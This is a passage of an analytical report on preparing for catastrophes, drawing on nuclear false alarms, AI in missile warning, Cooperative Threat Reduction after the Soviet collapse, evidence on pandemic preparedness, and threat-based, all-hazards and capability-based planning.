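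A channel is useful only if people send the right message and the recipient trusts it. Soviet leaders apparently learned of the November 1979 alarm from the American press. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* dismissed this as the start of a propaganda campaign, and the White House sent a sharp reply. In 1995 Norway gave Russia proper notice of its rocket, but officials failed to pass the notice on.

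From the early 1960s, the United States also fitted coded locks to many of its nuclear weapons, starting with those in Europe. A lock can stop a thief or a disobedient officer, but not a president who orders a launch because of a false alarm. Planners also had to limit such safeguards because they wanted the weapons to work whenever a president gave a genuine order.

In December 2021, Congress required an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons and their command and warning systems. Supporters, including former senator Sam Nunn, called it a "failsafe" review, after a similar study in the early 1990s. Cyberattack was a particular concern because an intruder could create a false warning or interfere with the data officers use to check one.

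### AI and the warning officer

Soviet engineers took automation unusually far in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. If nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with Soviet leaders was lost, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, was uneasy that so few people would be involved. But Perimeter may also have made launch on warning less tempting, since leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait before launching.

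The current debate is mostly about using AI to analyse warnings, and governments say people will still decide whether to launch. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this for the United States and China in November 2024. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that AI would help commanders make decisions faster but remain under human authority. Later that year the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, although the United States and Russia voted against it.

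There is a reasonable case for using AI to compare readings from every sensor. It could do this in seconds, leaving a president more of the available minutes, and it might recognise a reflection like the one in 1983. However, nobody has data from a real mass missile attack, so engineers would have to train it partly on simulations. If it merged readings from several sensors into a single assessment, one error could affect them all.

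In 1979 and 1980 officers caught the mistakes because they could look at the sensor data separately from NORAD's computed warning. An officer who saw only an AI system's conclusion would be much less likely to catch a mistake, even with full authority to reject the conclusion. The designers of the Soviet satellites were proud that computers assessed the data instead of people, according to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, and Petrov had to persuade his superiors that the computer was wrong.

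## Redirecting existing institutions: the Soviet collapse and Cooperative Threat Reduction

The officers who judged missile warnings assumed that any attack would come from a government in firm control of its weapons, and Western nuclear policy as a whole rested on the same assumption about the Soviet Union. When the Soviet state began to break up in 1991, the danger became that someone might steal or sell a weapon, or that four nuclear powers might replace one. No agency had a plan for this, but Congress redirected defence money to the problem within months. No government has since confirmed the loss of a Soviet warhead.

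### An arsenal in four countries

When the Soviet Union collapsed, it had more than 11,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015). Thousands of smaller "tactical" weapons, meant for the battlefield, brought the total to 27,000 or 30,000, depending on the source. NTI's *20 Years of reducing global dangers* (2012) also lists 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and tens of thousands of weapons scientists who could no longer support their families.

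Western leaders at first hoped that the central Soviet government would survive. Spring (1991), in *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, criticised President George H.W. Bush and the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, for using fears about the weapons to justify supporting it. Their preference was understandable, since one government is easier to deter and negotiate with than four, but they had little influence over whether it lasted.

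Congress later asked for a review of the American response. The National Academy of Sciences' opening chapter, *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, states that nobody could have predicted or planned for how events unfolded. This is true of the details, but CIA analysts had warned in April 1991 that hardliners might try to seize power.

### From the coup to the Nunn-Lugar act

Hardliners attempted a coup that August. They isolated the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications, including his link to the nuclear command system. The coup collapsed within three days. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, visited Moscow soon afterwards. Gorbachev told him that the nuclear weapons had stayed under control, but Nunn was not convinced.

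Nunn and his counterpart in the House of Representatives, Les Aspin, proposed letting the president spend $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union, including food and medicine. The United States was coming out of a recession, foreign aid was unpopular and the White House did not support the plan. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it in November.

That month a Harvard group published a study of Soviet nuclear weapons. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991) argued that the Soviet system for guarding the weapons depended on the society around it, because locks and codes were useful only if the guards were paid and still obeyed orders. Ashton Carter, the physicist who led the group, and William Perry, a former Pentagon official, briefed Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. The two senators then drafted a narrower bill focused on weapons, which passed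 the Senate by 86 votes to 8.

Nunn and Lugar attached their proposal to a bill about sending surplus tanks to NATO allies. The bill became law on 12 December 1991, less than two weeks before Gorbachev resigned. The U.S. Congress' *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* (1991) let the president transfer up to $400 million from existing defence accounts, about 0.14% of that year's defence budget, but did not allow money to be taken from training or major equipment repairs.

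The drafters planned for more than one outcome. They offered help to the Soviet Union, "its republics, and any successor entities", so the law still worked after the Soviet Union dissolved. They also listed several dangers, including an unstable division of the arsenal among new states, theft or sale of weapons, and the spread of weapons know-how abroad.

### What the programme reused

The programme became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, which had spent decades studying the effects of nuclear explosions, managed the contracts. The Department of Energy's laboratories supplied people who could handle and measure bomb material, and the State Department negotiated the agreements.

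Americans and Russians also had some practice working together. American inspectors had watched Soviet crews destroy missiles since 1988, under a treaty on intermediate-range weapons. That same year, scientists from both countries measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan. The academy's committee regards such contacts as important groundwork, especially on the Russian side.

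Paying a former adversary to disarm was new. American negotiators arrived at their first meeting in Moscow with "a blank sheet of paper" and asked the Russians what they needed. The American and Russian presidents signed a framework agreement on 17 June 1992 (Budjeryn 2017, *Sen. Sam Nunn*). To qualify for aid, a government had to commit to spending substantial sums of its own on disarmament, letting Americans verify the work, and not reusing material from old warheads in new ones. The act also encouraged repayment in oil or minerals.

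Some critics thought the money would help Russia rearm. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* called the programme a wasteful and dangerous illusion. If Russia would have scrapped a submarine anyway, America's paying to scrap it freed roubles for new weapons. This objection is stronger for the 2000s, when Russia could afford the work, than for the early 1990s, when it might have left the submarine to rust.

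### What the programme caused

The Pentagon credited the programme with helping to deactivate 7,616 warheads, 2,531 missiles, 1,187 launchers, 155 bombers and 33 submarines by 31 January 2014. A deactivated warhead is no longer deployed, but Russia may still have it in storage. Treaties and the new governments' own decisions also account for much of the total.

| Change | Main cause | The programme's part |
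|---|---|---|
| Tactical warheads returned to Russia by May 1992 | Decisions in Moscow, after Bush and Gorbachev announced cuts in autumn 1991 | Very little, since the framework agreement came a month later |
| Strategic warheads left Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus by November 1996 | Agreements with the three governments | Promises of aid, then equipment and money |
| Russia cut its missiles, bombers and submarines | The START treaty of 1991 | Paid for much of the dismantling and probably sped it up |
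| Uranium left Kazakhstan in November 1994 | Kazakhstan's decision to give it up | Organised and carried out the removal |

The first row matters most for judging the programme, because tactical warheads were the easiest to steal. Blair (1992) describes soldiers packing and moving thousands of them around the time of the breakup, which created a risk of theft in transit. The army that had guarded the weapons under Soviet rule brought them home before American aid could make much difference.

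The programme had more influence on the 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia (History News Network, *Secret documents reveal that US led effort to secure the post-Soviet nuclear*). In Kazakhstan, President Nursultan Nazarbayev promised in May 1992 to eliminate all nuclear weapons within seven years, before his government had signed any agreement on US help with dismantling them. He still asked Nunn and Lugar that November how much of the money his country could expect.

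Ukraine had more than 1,900 strategic warheads and hesitated until 1994 before agreeing to give them up. The Congressional Research Service concludes that promises of American help contributed to the final agreement, and GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) found that the programme had made dismantling easier for Ukraine. Both agencies work for Congress, so they had less reason than the Pentagon to overstate the programme's success. But Ukraine also received reactor fuel, and promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia broke its promise in 2014, and some Ukrainians now regret giving up the weapons. The National Security Archive argues that keeping them would have created enormous diplomatic, financial and environmental problems.

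### Project Sapphire

The clearest success involved highly enriched uranium that was not on anyone's list. It was left over from a Soviet submarine project and stored at the Ulba metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995) reports that American officials learned of it in autumn 1993 and were shocked at how poorly protected it was. Andy Weber, a diplomat at the American embassy, was the first American official to hear about it. He visited in March 1994 with an engineer from the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, who took samples for testing. According to Kazakhstan's account, reported in NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, Nazarbayev initiated the uranium's removal with Russia's full knowledge.

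The declassified *After Action report* gives the total mass as roughly 2,200 kilograms, including about 600 kilograms of uranium-235. That is 24 of the IAEA's significant quantities. The material came as metal chunks, oxide pellets, fuel rods and production waste, in 1,032 containers of different shapes.

A team of 31 Americans repacked the uranium into 448 shipping containers between 14 October and 11 November 1994, working twelve hours a day, six days a week. Two Air Force transport planes flew it to Delaware on 20 and 21 November, and trucks took it to Oak Ridge. The team complained of poor weather forecasts, insecure communications and too many people in charge (National Security Archive, 2014). Still, the three departments had removed the uranium about a year after learning that it existed. They already had aircraft, nuclear technicians and an embassy, and the programme let them combine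 these.

### Slow spending and unused plants

Most of the programme moved more slowly. In July 1992, GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) found that the programme had enough money, but officials had not yet assigned most of the $400 million to specific projects. By October 1994, the Pentagon had authority to spend more than $1 billion and was planning 36 projects, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994). Spending tripled over the eleven months to June 1995. By then the Pentagon also had its first comprehensive multiyear plan.

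Congress caused part of the delay. It required 15 days' notice before officials committed money, and a yearly certification that each recipient met six conditions, including one on human rights. The act favoured American technology and technicians, and officials in the new states did not know the Pentagon's contracting rules. GAO wrote more than 40 reports on the programme. The academy's committee thought this scrutiny might have made the programme politically safer, but that it also caused delays and a heavy administrative burden. Many members of Congress saw the programme as foreign aid, so it might not have survived with much less oversight.

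The two governments also argued about access. The United States wanted to see that Russia was properly using the equipment it had been given, while Russia wanted to protect military secrets. In September 1996 they still had not agreed on how Americans could check the use of a storage site that the United States was helping to build for bomb material. Russia never fully opened its biological weapons complex or many of its nuclear weapons sites.

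GAO reported in 2005 that two failed projects had cost nearly $200 million between 1993 and 2003. The Pentagon spent about $95 million on a plant to dispose of liquid rocket fuel, but Russia had used the fuel for commercial space launches. It spent a similar amount designing a plant to burn solid rocket fuel, first at Perm and then at Votkinsk, but local opposition stopped the plant at both sites. GAO concluded that better management could reduce the risk of such failures but never remove it, because the work depended on the recipient government's cooperation.

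That cooperation weakened as Russia grew richer. Russian officials objected that Americans could inspect Russian sites without offering similar access to their own, and they let the framework agreement expire in June 2013. Some civilian nuclear work continued under another agreement. In late 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and relations collapsed, Russia told the United States that it would no longer accept help securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

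### New countries and biological threats

By then the programme, which Congress had created for an emergency, had settled into large construction projects in the former Soviet Union. It did these well but was too slow for a different emergency. When Libya renounced its weapons in December 2003, American officials wanted to remove the equipment quickly in case Libya changed its mind. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Global Security Engagement* (2009), the Pentagon said it could not spare aircraft because of its wars. It also estimated that destroying Libya's chemical weapons would take longer and cost more than a small State Department fund had estimated. The fund, which could act regardless of other laws, got both jobs.

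In 2003 Congress first allowed the programme to spend money outside the former Soviet Union, but only up to $50 million and only on short projects. The first recipient was Albania, which had an old stock of chemical weapons. Congress loosened the limits in 2008, and in 2014 the United States destroyed Syrian chemical weapons aboard a ship.

Biological work grew to nearly 60% of the programme's funding in the Pentagon's budget request for 2016. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which runs the Pentagon's part of the programme, reports building or renovating more than 100 laboratories and storage sites. At first, the Pentagon's disease monitoring covered only germs on an American list of dangerous agents. Partner countries became more interested after it added diseases that their own people were catching. Laboratories that can identify an ordinary outbreak are more likely to have trained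 staff when an unusual one begins.

The programme now supports work in more than 30 countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia has turned against it and in 2022 accused the United States of using laboratories in Ukraine to develop biological weapons. UN officials said they knew of no such weapons programme. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that Kazakhstan, by contrast, has offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the Ulba plant as part of a possible peace deal with the United States.

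### Conditions and luck

Nunn could redirect the money because he chaired the committee that oversaw the defence budget, and because a small transfer required no new department or tax. He and Lugar also had a usable analysis in time, because the Harvard group had described the new danger while most officials still hoped to preserve the Soviet Union.

The programme also needed partners who wanted it to succeed. Russia's leaders wanted Russia to remain the region's only nuclear power, so they had their own reason to collect the weapons. The programme could do little without a government's consent. In Syria, American officials could not destroy the chemical weapons until the government agreed to give them up in September 2013.

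The task also suited the Pentagon because missiles and submarines are large, countable objects that a crew can cut up while an inspector watches. The programme also provided civilian work for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists, but the results of that effort are harder to judge because nobody knows how many would otherwise have sold their knowledge.

Other parts of the outcome depended on luck. The coup failed quickly, and the four nuclear republics separated without fighting. Nobody stole the uranium from Ulba before Weber heard about it. By July 1994, staff at Russia's two main weapons laboratories had gone three months without pay, and the American embassy warned that this made theft more likely.

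The programme spent little in its first three years, when the danger was probably greatest. Even if the chance of a disastrous theft had been 10% a year, there would have been a 73% chance of none in those three years. For much of that time the weapons were safe mainly because Soviet-trained guards, many of them badly paid, stayed at their posts.

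## How much the precedents prove

The response to the Soviet collapse went fairly well, but most of the other cases are well known because a plan failed. Investigators also studied the cases already knowing what had happened. Both facts limit what we can conclude about planning from these cases.

### Cases chosen for their failures

Governments hold inquiries into disasters but seldom into successful preparations, such as a wall that held back a flood. A collection of failures therefore can't show how often plans fail, or whether a feature the failed plans shared caused them to fail.

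Suppose that 95 of 100 institutions plan around a single scenario, five plan more broadly, and a fifth of each group fails in an emergency. A researcher who studied only the 20 failures would find that 19 of them, or 95%, had relied on a single scenario, and might blame the failures on that. But 76 of the 80 successes, also 95%, would have done the same.

Individual cases are better evidence of how plans fail. The flooding at Fukushima Daiichi is enough to show that one wave can disable a dozen generators. Comparing cases also helps if they started from similar positions, as Daiichi and Onagawa did. Onagawa's higher ground is therefore a convincing explanation for much of the difference in damage.

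### Judging warnings after the event

People tend to think a past event was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group learned nothing about how the event ended. Four other groups each read a different ending, presented as true. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been.

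English-speaking students who had read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students gave an ending a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending they read also changed which facts seemed important. A line about British officers learning caution after defeats seemed more relevant to students who had read of a British victory than to those who had read of a Gurkha one.

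Telling people to ignore what they knew made little difference. In the second experiment, students tried to answer as if they had not read the ending, but still rated it 9.2 points higher on average. In the third, students tried to guess the answers of others who had not read an ending, and the increase was 8.7 points.

The original results on hindsight bias may not be fully reliable. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of repeated studies, lists three attempts to reproduce them. One with 890 participants succeeded in 2021, but the other two failed, one of them in 2025. Many other experiments have found hindsight bias, so the effect is probably real, though its size is less certain.

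Inquiries are open to the same bias. A warning about coronaviruses stands out now among the thousands of documents that Hallett's team collected, but officials received it alongside warnings about dangers that never arrived. In 1976, American experts had good reasons to fear a swine influenza pandemic, and none came. An investigator would have to know how many equally credible warnings came to nothing to judge fairly whether officials should have acted on one.

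This weakens the claim that TEPCO's managers should have believed the 15.7-metre estimate, since they had looked for traces of such a wave and found none. It matters less for Exercise Alice. The health department never assigned the exercise's recommendations to anyone, which would have been a failure by its own standards even if COVID-19 had never appeared.

### Whether the scenario was to blame

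An institution can choose a poor scenario and still fail mainly for other reasons. The table groups the cases by the type of failure that fits best and lists another contributing factor for each.

| Case | Best-fitting failure | Another factor |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 2009 | Planners misjudged the size | Britain signed a vaccine contract without a break clause |
| COVID-19 in Britain | Planners left the event out | Officials did not finish the work that exercises had shown was needed |
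| Iraq's hidden programme | Planners left the event out | The IAEA did not use some of its powers |
| The Khan network | Planners left the event out | Governments that knew about Khan had other priorities |
| Three Mile Island | The plan failed in practice | Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Planners misjudged the size | TEPCO took no interim measures after its 2008 estimates |
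| American false alarms, 1979–80 | Equipment and procedures failed, but officers caught the errors | Engineers had not built in checks on outgoing messages |
| Soviet collapse | Closest to unforeseeable | Western leaders hoped the Soviet government would survive |

In five of the eight cases, the main problem was the type or size of event that planners had chosen. Others could reasonably sort the cases differently. Someone who thinks training was a minor problem at Three Mile Island, for instance, would put that accident among the events that planners left out.

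In the British case, the causes are hard to separate. Hallett's summary lists nine flaws, starting with preparation for the wrong pandemic and including an overly complex system of responsible bodies, weak leadership and a failure to learn from exercises. She adds that health and social care were already running close to or beyond capacity, and that high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity made the population more vulnerable. She does not estimate how much each flaw contributed, and wants the government to adopt all her recommendations together.

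Some evidence from within Britain does suggest that planning for the wrong scenario contributed to the gaps in its preparations. The same government, with the same budget and many of the same officials, had the protective equipment and modellers that its influenza plans required, but not the mass testing that those plans left out. A general shortage of money or competence would not explain this pattern well. But a better scenario would not have prevented some failures, such as the faulty test kits in the United States.

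### Readiness scores and COVID-19 deaths

Comparing successful and unsuccessful countries avoids the problem of studying only failures. The Global Health Security Index made this possible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, and the United States ranked first. The scores cover each country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, its health system, its international commitments and its "risk environment", which includes effective government, public trust and inequality.

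Early results suggested that preparation had made things worse. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reported a correlation of 0.31 between countries' scores and their deaths per million in the first months of the pandemic, so better-prepared countries tended to have slightly more deaths. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.)

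This odd result had three main causes. Countries with good laboratories and death records counted more of their dead, while some countries with weak testing counted only one or two in every hundred. High-scoring countries are also mostly rich and have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) adds that the virus reached these countries earlier. Timing mattered even within Europe. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared Britain and the larger EU countries and found that the correlation between index scores and death rates was 0.52 early on, disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021.

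*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that the estimated link between preparedness and deaths reversed when researchers corrected the data. At 300 days after a country's first case, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. After the researchers accounted for missing deaths, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after they also adjusted for age, 10% fewer. None of these figures ruled out chance, and only the last came close.

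Two larger studies made similar corrections and disagreed. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) examined 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption.

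Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, compared index scores with excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) in 183 countries. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number who would have died if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age. The correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before this correction and −0.39 after it. Higher scores were still associated with lower mortality when they adjusted for national income, and when they used the 2019 scores instead of the 2021 scores.

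But the link vanished when they replaced their estimates of excess deaths with those of WHO or *The Economist*. They point out that those estimates rely more heavily on reported deaths, but their own came from a model that filled in missing data, which could have created part of the link. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a tie disclosed on the GHS Index website.

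The comparison also depends on geography. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson analyzed islands separately from other places. A non-island place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its index score were ten points higher. On islands, the score made no difference. Average mortality was also much lower there, at 59 per 100,000 compared with 193 elsewhere, which the researchers attribute to border controls.

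Wealth may explain much of the rest. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that higher index scores were associated with lower mortality across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the index may mainly reflect a country's broader strengths. But splitting 59 countries left small groups, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

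Taken together, these studies moderately support the claim that preparation helped, and they do not support the claim that it was useless or harmful. They are less useful for judging scenarios, because the index records little about which emergency a country planned for. It does record whether a country had a national plan for health emergencies and whether it had planned for measures such as distancing. Ledesma and colleagues found that both were associated with lower mortality, but after they adjusted for income, the associations were too weak to rule out chance. The risk environment had the strongest association of any category, and the only one that held across all three sets of death estimates. Competent government and public trust may therefore matter more than what a plan contains.

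### South Korea, Taiwan and Canada

South Korea and Taiwan had prepared for a coronavirus before COVID-19 arrived. In 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where the outbreak infected 186 people, mostly in hospitals, and killed 38. The government then built more isolation rooms, let investigators use phone and bank card records to trace contacts, and created a fast way to approve new tests. In December 2019 its disease control agency held an exercise about a family who returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. South Korea approved its first commercial coronavirus test on 4 February 2020.

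Taiwan had a severe SARS outbreak in 2003, when officials sealed off a hospital in Taipei with patients and staff inside. The government later set up a permanent command centre for epidemics. On 31 December 2019, the day it learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan, it began checking passengers on flights from the city. By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven COVID-19 deaths. South Korea, with a population of roughly 52 million, had recorded about 900.

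Neither government had predicted COVID-19. Both had prepared for a repeat of their last epidemic, and the next one was similar. British planners had a SARS scenario too, but assumed the outbreak would stay small. The countries differed more in how large an outbreak they were ready for than in which disease they imagined, so their experience doesn't show that governments need to predict the next threat better.

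Much of what South Korea and Taiwan built could also be used against other diseases. A fast approval process works for any new test, and a command centre works for any epidemic. Contact tracing is more specific, and would be less effective against influenza, which passes from person to person more quickly. So these cases support using a vivid, specific scenario to persuade a government to act, then building abilities that don't depend on that scenario.

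Both governments were better prepared for some stages of the pandemic than for others. Taiwan had kept the virus out so successfully that it was slow to vaccinate, and only about 1% of its people had received a dose when a large outbreak began in May 2021. More than 10,000 people died there in 2022, after a more contagious variant arrived.

Geography is another possible explanation. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so travellers have to arrive by air or sea. Geography is a weaker explanation for South Korea, which at first barred only foreigners who had been in the province around Wuhan, and which controlled a large outbreak in the city of Daegu without a national lockdown.

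Experience of a similar disease evidently wasn't enough to protect Canada from COVID-19. Canada also had a serious SARS outbreak, with more than 40 deaths, and set up a national public health agency in response, but it still recorded more than 15,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. Most deaths in the first wave were in care homes, which had long-standing staff shortages.

### Why institutions keep a scenario

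Planners often start with the last emergency because they know it can happen and have data on it. H5N1 shaped the plans used in the 2009 pandemic, and the attacks of September 2001 led to a list of American planning scenarios mostly about terrorism. A new scenario has to compete for attention with an event that ministers remember.

Money and expertise then make the choice harder to change. A department with a budget for influenza buys antiviral drugs, hires influenza specialists and asks them to advise on the next plan. Its officials would risk losing funds if they said the threat mattered less than before. They also write the exercises, which, like Cygnus, may test only the response they already expect to need.

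A plan can also survive because it reassures people. The American sociologist Lee Clarke argued in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that when nobody knows how to control a danger, organisations may still write detailed plans to persuade regulators and the public that they can. He called these plans "fantasy documents". The plans often compare the danger to something familiar. American civil defence officials, for example, treated the evacuation of cities before a nuclear war as a larger version of evacuations they had already managed.

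One of Clarke's main examples is the plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. The oil companies' consortium had promised to reach a spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, the barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service, and help took more than twice that long to arrive. An even purer example is the SARS contingency plan that British risk assessments cited for years and that Hallett never managed to obtain.

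Clarke chose extreme cases. A plan can reassure people and still work. For example, Britain's advance vaccine contracts let ministers promise enough doses for everyone, and the contracts also delivered vaccine. An outsider can tell a working plan from a fantasy by checking whether anyone has paid for the equipment, trained the staff and tried the hardest step.

Voters also give politicians little reason to prepare. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but on average did not respond to spending on preparedness. Doubling relief raised the party's vote share by about half a percentage point.

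Yet preparedness was far better value than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent about 16 times as much on relief (an average of $3.05 billion a year) as on preparedness ($195 million). The $15 figure is uncertain because it depends on a statistical estimate of how much damage preparedness prevented, but even a third of that return would justify spending more.

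They suggest several reasons for the voters' behaviour. Relief mostly goes directly to individuals, while preparedness pays for shared works such as flood defences. The benefits of preparedness may also come after the president has left office, and nobody can see the damage it prevents. A later survey-based study, described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), found that people opposed the spending because they lacked information about its advantages rather than experience with disasters.

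Voters' neglect of preparedness is better evidence for underfunding than for a poor choice of scenario, since it applies whatever the scenario. But it also helps explain why an old scenario stays in use. A minister who adds a new one has to find money for it now, and will probably get no credit from voters if the preparations work.

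## Planning by threat, by common function and by capability

Officials who want to rely less on one past emergency when planning can write plans for more threats, strengthen the services that most emergencies require, or use many scenarios to work out which capabilities they need. All three methods still require someone to choose scenarios.

### One plan for each danger

In threat-specific planning, officials list risks, rank them by likelihood and impact, and ask the department that knows most about each one to plan for it. The resulting plans are separate, each with its own experts, supplies and triggers.

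Planning by threat allows detailed preparation. A flood plan can list the streets that will flood first, and a smallpox plan can specify who gets the vaccine. It works best for dangers that are common and well measured, because planners can check their assumptions against the last few events.

Planners who write a separate plan for each threat have no plan for a danger that nobody listed. The plans can also rely on the same resources. If the plans for a flood, a fuel shortage and an epidemic all call for the same 500 army drivers, each may look sound on its own, but the country could not carry out two of them at once.

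### From civil defence to all hazards

In all-hazards planning, planners identify the tasks that responders have had to carry out in many kinds of emergency and build one system to perform them. The system usually has a single chain of command, shared warning and radio networks, shelters, and agreements to borrow staff from neighbouring areas. Planners then write one general plan, with short annexes for hazards that require special measures.

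In the United States this approach grew out of civil defence. From 1951 the federal government paid for sirens, supplies and local offices to protect civilians from a Soviet attack. No attack came, and local officials wanted to use the same staff and equipment for the floods and tornadoes they did face. Sociologists at the Disaster Research Center, founded at Ohio State University in 1963, gave them a good argument for doing so. They sent teams to study communities after disasters, partly with money from civil defence officials who wanted to know how people would behave after a nuclear attack. They found that very different disasters caused many of the same problems, such as warning people, sheltering them and getting organisations to work together.

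By the late 1970s state governors were complaining that they had to deal with too many federal agencies, each responsible for part of an emergency. President Carter merged several of them into FEMA, which began work on 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island. FEMA took over civil defence from the Pentagon and disaster relief from the housing department.

The merger left open which emergency mattered most. In the 1980s FEMA spent heavily on secret preparations to keep the government running during a nuclear war. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, the federal response was so slow that some members of Congress wanted to abolish the agency. Two years later Congress repealed the old civil defence law and moved its powers into the disaster relief law, extending them to every hazard.

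Other preparations disappeared with the Soviet threat. *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes much of federal planning as lapsing or becoming outdated after the Berlin Wall fell. All-hazards planning therefore does not guarantee steady attention, since politicians may still fund shared services because they fear one particular threat.

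### From scenarios to capabilities

Capability-based planning comes largely from military planning. *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* explains how to do it under uncertainty and within a limited budget. Paul Davis wrote it for the Pentagon in 2002 while working at RAND, a research institute that advises the US government.

For nearly four decades, the Pentagon had mostly decided what forces it needed by imagining one or two wars in detail. This worked reasonably well during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union was such a large and varied threat that forces built to fight it could do many other things. In the 1990s planners replaced the Soviet threat with two simultaneous wars, against Iraq and North Korea, and fixed the enemy's strength, the length of warning and the day each side would move. Davis thought the mistake was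 treating one or two detailed cases as if they covered everything that might happen, not planning against threats in itself.

Making the imagined war bigger doesn't solve this. An enemy needs time to assemble a huge army, so a scenario with a huge army includes plenty of warning for the defenders. A smaller attack without warning could be harder to stop. A scenario can be very demanding in one respect and easy in another, and planners who call it the worst case may not notice the easy part.

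The alternative procedure has five steps:

1. Planners list many possible scenarios in broad terms. Davis's own list had 15, from a Chinese attack on Taiwan to a war between India and Pakistan.
2. They vary the details within each scenario, including the warning time, the allies, the enemy's strategy and the terrain.
3. They work out which tasks would be both important and difficult, and choose a way to measure success at each.
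4. They test possible forces, equipment and methods against the whole range of cases, and record where each would succeed or fail.
5. They decide which gaps to fill with the money available.

One task Davis examined was stopping an armoured invasion within 100 kilometres. An army that meets little resistance can advance 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so the defenders might have only a day. Analysts varied the invaders' speed and numbers, how long their air defences would keep American aircraft away, how many aircraft were available on the first day, and how many vehicles each could destroy. The defenders met the goal only when several of these factors were favourable together. If the air defences held out for five days, for instance, results were poor. Davis concluded that what forces could do in the first days often mattered more than their total size, and he favoured a permanent joint headquarters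 that could take command at once.

He also gave an example from 1979, when he led a Pentagon study of possible wars in the Persian Gulf that used an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait as its illustration. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, planners switched to the defence of Iran. But the study had led the Pentagon to buy ships that could carry equipment for Marine brigades anywhere in the world. When Iraq did invade Kuwait in 1990, the ships were ready, although planners had spent most of the decade on another scenario. This is useful evidence for the method, though it comes from someone who helped apply it. It was also a fairly easy test, because both scenarios required the United States to move forces quickly to the same region.

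Davis acknowledged that the method has limits. Existing units are rarely exactly what commanders need, so commanders must also practise combining and adapting them. Some units are less independent than they look. Sending one army brigade abroad can leave the rest of its division almost unable to operate, because the brigade and the division share support staff. A health service could face the same problem if it lent out a team that several hospitals relied on. Planners also still need specific scenarios to work from.

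### Looking for acceptable results in many futures

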